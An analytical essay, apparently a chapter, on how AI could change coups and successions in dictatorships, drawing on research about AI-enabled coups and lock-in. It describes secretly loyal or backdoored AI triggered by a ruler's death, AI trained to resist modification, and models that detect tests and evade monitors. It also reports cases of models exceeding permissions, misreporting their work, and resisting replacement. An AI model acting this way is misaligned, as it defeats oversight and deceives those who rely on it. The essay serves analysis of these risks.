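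## When AI replaces soldiers and officials: the contest over who commands it next

An unageing ruler's sudden death could start a fight because the people around him have followers of their own. A general can bring soldiers, and a minister can bring officials who owe him their jobs. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could one day do the work of those followers and be loyal to the ruler alone.

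The AI in this scenario surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design, hacking and public administration, and it can control robots that do a soldier's work. A ruler could use it to replace his soldiers and officials, and eventually the close allies who helped him take power. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The winning coalition would shrink to the few people who maintain the machines, or perhaps to nobody.

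At present, security forces limit what a government can do even when none of them is planning a coup. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out, they can overthrow the government, let others overthrow it, or refuse particular orders. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, an order that machines obeying the defence minister would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

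Davidson and colleagues describe two more dangers that could help someone other than the ruler. AI could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the state while working for someone else. And a few insiders could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The researchers worry most about seizures of power in democracies, but they expect the same methods to work in autocracies. A claimant could also use them just after a ruler dies.

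### Succession and the fall of totalitarian states

80,000 Hours says totalitarian regimes have ended because of some combination of foreign enemies, resistance at home and the "succession problem", and suggests that AI could help a ruler overcome all three. Its example of a failed succession is the Soviet Union, which collapsed a few years after Gorbachev came to power.

This is a different problem from the one Herz described. The Communist Party had survived five changes of leader, and the handover to Gorbachev in 1985 was peaceful. The old system ended because of what he did once in power. Machines that obeyed their commander could not have protected it from him, since he would have been their commander. To protect it, they would have needed instructions that stayed in force after the people who gave them had died.

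80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It assumes a 5% chance that a dictator would succeed if the technology existed and he tried, which implies a less than 20% chance that both conditions are met. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. These numbers are little more than guesses, as 80,000 Hours admits. They also concern regimes that dominate much of the world for a very long time. A dictator could automate the army of a single country, and change how his successor comes to power, without coming close to that kind of dominance.

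### What AI systems can do already

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers they described depended on AI far more advanced than any that then existed. The best newer evidence comes from software development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, was writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. AI companies expect their systems to develop successors without any human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

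People check very little of this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so staff read about one in a million at most. Standard tests have also failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

The companies themselves supplied most of these figures, and writing software is very different from policing a hostile city. The evidence makes it more plausible that insiders could tamper with AI unnoticed, but it does not show that AI could command an army or run a ministry.

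Surveillance needs much less advanced technology than replacing soldiers does. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government, and finds that the features enabling those practices do not require highly accurate or advanced AI. A ruler could therefore have an AI-assisted secret police long before he could do without soldiers.

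### Generals with nobody to command

Mughal princes built up their own armies in the provinces. A prince could not do this if the machines that replaced soldiers took orders only from the capital. The ruler's death might then lead to a quarrel among a few people in the palace instead of a civil war.

But whoever won the quarrel would gain more than a usurper does today. Suppose a general values complete control of the country at 100. If he needs soldiers and officials to keep it, he has to give away 60 in rewards and keeps 40. With obedient machines, he keeps all 100. Suppose also that a failed coup would cost him 60, because he would lose his life and his present privileges. If the gain from success is G, a coup is worth attempting when its chance of success, p, satisfies

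p > 60 / (60 + G)

The threshold is 60% for a general who needs human supporters and 37.5% for one who can rely on machines.

A general who expects machines to replace him has less to lose from a failed coup. If he would lose only 30 if it failed, the threshold falls to about 23%. He also has reason to act while he still commands soldiers. A ruler who tries to replace his generals could therefore provoke a coup before the machines are ready. The ruler might reduce this danger by automating the capital's garrison first, or by hiding how far he intends to go.

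*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because plotters could take over the AI through political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders or cyber-attacks. A usurper might not need most of the machines. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. If much of the army's software had the same flaw, a plotter who found it could seize much of the army at once.

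### Loyalty that does not depend on health

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, news that a ruler has cancer weakens his supporters' loyalty because they stand to lose their privileges. Obedient machines have no privileges to lose, so they would keep obeying him. With armies of such machines, Marcos and Mobutu might have kept military control until they died.

The few people with access to the machines would still care about the ruler's health. They might have more to fear from his death than generals do today, because a new ruler who controlled the machines might need none of them. In the model, that risk would slightly increase the ruler's advantage over a rival while he was healthy, but the advantage would still almost disappear as he neared death. A dying ruler would have fewer wavering supporters to worry about, but each could do far more damage.

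*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents are not deterred by threats of punishment or motivated by attachment to the regime. A ruler can promote some wavering officers and frighten others, but neither method would work on AI that had stopped obeying him. He would also face growing numbers of citizens who had lost their jobs to AI.

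This argument is strongest if developers cannot make AI reliably obedient. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Davidson and colleagues think AI could help someone seize power whether or not developers solve this problem. They add that a usurper might unknowingly use AI that only pretended to serve him and later lose power to it.

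### Plots that need fewer people

80,000 Hours expects surveillance and advanced lie detection to help dictators find conspirators early. This would work best against large plots. If a coup needs 20 people, each with a 10% chance of giving it away, the plot has a 12% chance of staying secret (0.9²⁰). If better surveillance raises each person's chance to 30%, the plot's chance of staying secret falls below 0.1%.

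When machines do the fighting, two insiders might be enough for a coup. Even under the better surveillance, their plot has a 49% chance of staying secret, about four times the chance for the 20-person plot under the weaker surveillance. An engineer acting alone would not have to tell anyone. The ruler could record everything his engineers did, but he would have to trust whoever ran the recording system.

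That person would probably be the security chief, who might also be among the first to learn that the ruler was ill. If Beria had controlled an automated army as well as the police, his colleagues would have had no officers they could ask to arrest him.

### A hidden loyalty that waits for a death

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal AI model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. Researchers can already train such loyalties into models that anyone can download, and tests that look only at a model's responses can miss them. The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither example involves weapons, but they show that models can favour someone without disclosing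 it.

According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, an AI model's hidden loyalty can depend on a narrow trigger or on the model's continuous assessment of its situation. The trigger could be the announcement of the ruler's death, and until then the machines would obey all his orders. The person they were secretly loyal to would in effect be a crown prince whom nobody knew about, with a crown prince's reason to want the ruler dead. The ruler could not dismiss him without first discovering who he was.

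*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out what such a plan would require. The AI would have to be loyal in the way the principal intended, hide its loyalty, and be capable and well placed enough to act on it. According to the essay, a secretly loyal AI would probably behave well for a long time while passing the loyalty on to the systems it helps to build. Because later training might remove the loyalty, the plotter would also have to make the AI resist being changed. The essay identifies foreign states and the leaders of AI companies, including senior technical staff who can get around security rules, as the main concern. A dictator's chief engineer would be in a similar position.

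The essay also argues that defenders have several advantages. A hidden loyalty must favour somebody, and the essay counts only about 25 high-priority suspects worldwide. At a dictator's court the list could be even shorter. The ruler's staff could simulate his death to see whom the machines obeyed. They could compare AI from several developers, since one plotter is unlikely to have corrupted all of it. They could also check people's instructions to the AI that builds other AI for suspicious requests. If they caught a plotter, they could stop him from trying again.

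A dictator would find these defences harder to use than a company would. The people who can run the tests might be the ones he suspects, and if he purged every engineer he distrusted, he might have nobody left to maintain his army. The machines might also recognise a simulated death as a test and hide their loyalty, since Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated.

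### A ruler in a coma

An invented case shows how these dangers could combine. A 68-year-old ruler has a stroke and falls into a coma, and his doctors give him even odds of waking. The machines guarding the capital and the frontier obey only him as long as he can give orders. When he can't, they obey any two of three people with digital keys: his heir, security chief and chief engineer.

| | If soldiers and police are human | If machines obey any two keys |
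|---|---|---|
| Heir | Has a claim that officers can support, but no troops of his own | Has one key, but needs a partner to use his claim |
| Security chief | Commands police, who may refuse to fight the army | Has one key, learns of the coma first and controls access to the ruler |
| Chief engineer | Commands nobody | Has one key and may be able to stop or alter the machines |

When the forces are human, the heir has the best position, because officers who want to avoid a fight know whom to support. The security chief could arrest the heir, but would then have to win over many officers, any of whom might refuse or wait for the ruler to wake. The contest could take weeks, and if the army split, thousands could die.

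With machines, two people could settle the succession before morning. It could still go peacefully, because the machines do not move until two people agree, and all three might prefer to wait. But each has to worry that the other two will act without him. Suppose the security chief values his present position at 30, sharing command with one partner at 50, and being left out at nothing. The engineer suggests that they use their keys together. If the security chief agrees and the ruler then wakes and regains command, he loses everything, so at even odds agreeing is worth 25. If he refuses, he keeps his 30 unless the engineer persuades the heir instead. Let r be the chance of that. He should agree if

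25 > 30 × (1 − r)

which is true whenever r is above one in six. Even a modest fear of being left out is enough to make him act. The partners could also make sure that the ruler never woke, which would raise the value of agreeing to 50.

Any partnership would be unstable. If complete control is worth 100, then however the three people divide it, two of them will have no more than 67 between them and would gain by taking everything. Until two of them act, all three can keep switching sides. Once two have acted, they could cancel the third person's key, and the engineer might then find a way to cancel his partner's. Nobody could make the partners keep an agreement, just as Murad could not make Aurangzeb keep theirs.

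The losers would have less to bargain with than Mughal nobles such as Jaswant Singh, because an heir without a key or followers has little to offer. The winners might spare him as harmless or kill him, and Egorov and Sonin's model predicts more executions where few people can compete for power. The engineer would be harder to deal with, because the winners might need him to keep the machines running, yet he could have left himself a way back into the system. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a spectrum of attacks on AI from sabotage to subversion, and an engineer who could not take over the machines might still disable them.

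The machines also need reliable information about whether the ruler is in a coma. Davidson and colleagues note that AI usually has less context than a person and is easier to fool, for example with false information about recent events. The security chief could tell the machines that the ruler had woken, then issue orders in his voice, much as courtiers once used doubles of Süleyman I and Shah Jahan. Or the heir could produce a court ruling that his father was no longer fit to rule, and the security chief could respond with a ruling that he was. Davidson and colleagues have no firm answer to what AI should do when authorities disagree about the law. They warn that AI trained to defer completely to a committee could let the committee stage a coup.

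They suggest putting different officers in charge of different machines, or requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of machines. They also recommend buying military AI from several suppliers and fitting off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. The LessWrong version of *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that strict access rules should apply to executives too, and that the tools for testing AI should come from a different source than the AI.

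Davidson and colleagues designed their safeguards mainly for democracies, but a dictator could want some of them for his own protection. Splitting command among officers would make it harder for one plotter to seize the whole army. But the ruler would then have generals again, and they would have the old difficulty of agreeing on a successor. If he kept sole access, nobody else would have authority to command the machines while he was in a coma, and the engineer might be the only person able to control them.

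## Rule that continues after death: AI bound by instructions, copied minds and AI rulers

When the ruler fell into a coma, the machines obeyed whichever two people used their keys. A ruler could try to avoid such a contest for control by giving the machines standing instructions to follow after his death, whoever was then in charge. Machines instructed to preserve the Soviet system, for example, would have blocked Gorbachev's reforms.

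### The claim and its conditions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a regime could keep such instructions in force for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. With AGI, a regime could preserve a detailed record of its aims without loss and build institutions of AI systems that faithfully pursued those aims. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, little on Earth could end it.

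They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about faithfulness. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share its designers' aims (the alignment problem), and an AI's aims might also shift later. They argue only that such a regime is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

They also think the regime would face an easier version of the alignment problem than AI companies do. It could use AI no smarter than people and study each system for a long time, because it could forbid anyone to build a better one. But this assumes that the regime already dominates the world. A dictator with foreign enemies could not safely move so slowly.

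Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, allows that a single country could set up such a system, but says it would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could keep a stable share of power. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and he cares more about whether a regime's values persist than about whether the regime does.

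A ruler could start with a temporary arrangement and extend it. MacAskill imagines leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, seven of them cover 1,270 years. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, the leaders have a 48% chance of lasting through all seven. But keeping the chance at 90% means cutting the yearly risk of losing power from about 1% in the first period to less than 0.02% in the last, far below the risk that even kings under primogeniture faced.

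In the Cold Takes article *Weak point in "most important century"*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, though they describe machines that nobody has built yet.

### An heir chosen by rule

The simplest use for such machines would be to install an heir. The ruler chooses a rule of succession, such as that his eldest living child succeeds him. The machines obey him until he dies and then obey his successor under that rule.

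This would largely solve the coordination problem. The garrison general would not have to guess whom the frontier general would support, because neither could stop the heir from taking command. In Togo and Turkmenistan, insiders pushed aside the speakers of parliament who were next in line under the constitution. If machines had enforced the constitution, each speaker would have commanded an army as soon as the president died.

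AI might also enforce deals between rival heirs. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could jointly design AI that holds them all to a compromise. It might have held Aurangzeb to his contract with Murad. For treaties between countries, MacAskill adds that each side must be able to verify that all the other's military and police AI will obey the treaty. Such verification would probably require a much better understanding of how AI works internally than anyone has today.

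The crown-prince problem is harder to solve, and much depends on whether the ruler can change the rule while he is alive. In the invented case, the son's threshold for rebelling is 70% if he is sure of inheriting. If he thinks there is a 5% chance each year that his father will replace him, he has a 46% chance of still being the heir in 15 years, and his threshold falls to 32%.

A ruler who could not change the succession rule would have a more patient heir, but he would be stuck with that heir even if the heir proved cruel or incompetent. A compromise might let him change the rule with a year's notice. The rejected heir would then remain next in line for a year, with little to gain by staying loyal.

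Automatic succession also makes murder more tempting. An heir today has to remove the ruler and then win over the officers, but an heir whom machines will install only has to make sure the ruler dies. A son with a 20% chance of winning a coup might have an 80% chance of getting away with poison, which is above even the patient heir's threshold. The rule could exclude an heir who killed the ruler, but then someone would have to decide who was guilty, and whoever was next in line after the heir could kill the ruler and frame the heir.

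The ruler could also keep the heir's name secret. Chinese emperors in the eighteenth century sealed the name in a box in the palace, which officials opened only after the emperor's death. Machines could make this method more powerful, because the person they named would immediately command the army. An heir who did not know he had been chosen would have less reason to kill the ruler. But the ruler's supporters would not know whether the next ruler would keep them, so a secret heir would do little to hold their loyalty when the ruler fell ill. The engineers who maintained the machines might also be able to read or change the name.

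An heir who took power with full command of the machines could abolish the succession rule, and it would then have settled only one succession. For the rule to last, the machines would have to refuse orders from the living ruler that a dead one had forbidden.

### A dead ruler's instructions

MacAskill describes how a regime could use an AGI to enforce a constitution. The regime would train the AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the country, or build every military and police machine to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later systems still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution.

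No constitution can cover every case. Finnveden and colleagues note that people cannot tell what those who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because writing records too little of what they believed. An AI could learn much more by discussing difficult cases with the ruler while he was alive. When a new case came up after his death, the regime would start a fresh copy of that AI, explain the situation and ask for a decision.

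The fresh copy would know nothing about events since the ruler's death, so its decision would depend on whoever briefed it. Süleyman II was in a similar position when he left confinement to become sultan.

Suppose a ruler left an AI instructions to keep the country independent and never to allow foreign troops on its soil. Eighty years later, a powerful neighbour is about to invade, and an ally offers to send soldiers. The AI might accept them if the summary it is given starts with the invasion, but refuse them if the summary starts with the ally's past betrayals.

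Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies, giving each a different summary, and letting them compare their views. If the copies still disagree, the regime can choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic. That fallback would work for many disputes, but here either choice could destroy the regime.

A regime could also prevent new cases by stopping technological progress, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. It could even ban philosophy that might lead its AI to question the original aims. Only a regime without serious foreign rivals could stagnate for long without being conquered.

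AI companies already have to decide how their systems should interpret unclear instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document on how its AI should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now understand what people intend and value instead of simply following their words literally. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully meet this standard. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that models should also ask for clarification when they need it.

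A dead ruler cannot clarify his instructions to the AI. He could appoint someone to interpret them after his death, but that person would gain much of a ruler's power and would need a successor too. If he appointed a council instead, its members could form factions and disagree about his wishes.

### A copy of the ruler

A ruler might prefer to leave behind a copy of himself. A whole brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and choose as its owner would. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s making either an emulation or an AI that closely imitated his personality. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference his regime might have lasted indefinitely.

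An emulation of the ruler could keep his human supporters loyal while he was dying, provided it still needed them. Suppose they believed that the emulation would take over and that each of them had a 95% chance of being kept on. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the dying ruler's advantage over a rival would then be 0.86 instead of 0.09, almost as high as when he was healthy.

The copies might be less reliable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness and could conflict with the others. If one copy of Stalin commanded the army and another led the party, each would know how the other dealt with rivals, and neither would have the better claim to be Stalin. The copies would also become less alike, since one that spent ten years on the frontier would have different experiences from one that stayed in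 Moscow.

Copies of a ruler who cared only about a cause might cooperate, because any of them would serve it equally well in power. But MacAskill expects the people most likely to become global dictators to be unusually prone to narcissism and psychopathy, which would make their copies more likely to quarrel.

He also expects digital people to be able to change their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A ruler could use this to make his copies care more about the regime than about themselves. But an engineer who could edit a copy could also make it loyal to himself, and the other copies might not notice.

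Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before whole brain emulation, and think a regime would have more control over a mind's goals if it designed the mind than if it emulated a human brain. If they are right, a ruler who wanted to govern after his death would probably have to rely on an AI that resembled him or followed his instructions.

### When one AI ruler replaces another

An AI ruler would not age, and if the regime kept copies of it in many places, an assassin could not end its rule by destroying a single computer. But better AI would eventually become available, and replacing one model with another is also a succession.

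The old model might be the best judge of whether the new one shared its aims, and it would have a reason to object if the new one did not, since its own aims would suffer. If it refused an upgrade that the engineers wanted, the engineers might have to choose between obeying their ruler and deposing it. Its designers could train it to accept replacement, but that would also make it easier for a usurper to replace.

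Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new model only slightly more capable than the systems that test it, and using many testers for each decision. The regime could instead stop improving its AI, which would avoid such successions but could leave the country defenceless against rivals that kept improving theirs.

Even a small risk at each replacement adds up. If a new model has a 99% chance of keeping the regime's original aims, the aims have a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements. If testers catch and correct nine failures out of ten, that chance rises to about 90%, but over 1,000 replacements it falls to 37% even with testing.

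### Stored copies and slow drift

Stored copies protect very well against accidents. Suppose a regime keeps the record of its aims at ten sites, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰. Computers can also correct smaller errors by storing information several times and using the version found in most copies.

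The same method can correct some mistakes in judgement. If nine AI systems each have a 10% chance of misinterpreting an instruction, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will get it wrong about once in 1,100 cases. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong decision is still 10%.

A perfectly preserved instruction can also be unclear. A perfect record would have shown whether the Ottoman clause on killing brothers came from Mehmed II, but sultans could still have disagreed about when killing them was "fitting".

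Retraining creates another risk because it changes the system that interprets the record. An AI commander has to learn about new weapons and enemies, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that this learning might also change its goals. They suggest frequently resetting systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. An AI reset every month would have little time to develop new goals, but it would also forget what it had learned about the frontier.

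A regime that compares each new model only with its predecessor can miss gradual drift. Suppose testers allow a difference of up to two points on some scale, and each model differs from its predecessor by one point in the same direction. Every model would pass, even though the twentieth successor is 20 points from the original. If testers compared each model with the original instead, the third successor would fail. This is why MacAskill's proposal to reload the original is useful. But after centuries of progress, the original might no longer understand its successors well enough to test them.

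### How reliably AI stays within its orders today

All these designs assume that AI will follow its instructions when nobody is able to correct it. Companies have had mixed results with this even when people are watching. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes gave inaccurate reports of what it had or had not done.

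Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in these two respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and preventing it from giving up too easily. A ruler would face the same trade-off with an AI commander, which might exceed its orders if it was too determined and lose battles if it gave up too easily.

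OpenAI could keep its older model and try again. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the systems' internet access. In both cases people noticed a problem and still had the power to act. If a ruler's machines disobeyed him only after his death, he could not correct them, and anyone else with the power to correct them could also use that power to take over.

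The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not clearly solve the problem. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

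This evidence shows that a more capable model can be less obedient than its predecessor, so a regime could not assume that each upgrade would make its army more reliable. It is much weaker evidence on whether reliable obedience is possible. OpenAI's models are commercial assistants, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults looked more like excessive eagerness than loyalty to someone else. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a regime with far more time for testing, and better tools for understanding what an AI is thinking, than a company competing for customers has.

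Good test results from a later system would also leave some doubt. If an AI installed the right heir in all 1,000 simulated successions, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 0.3%. But that figure would apply to the real succession only if the AI behaved the same way when the ruler was actually dead.
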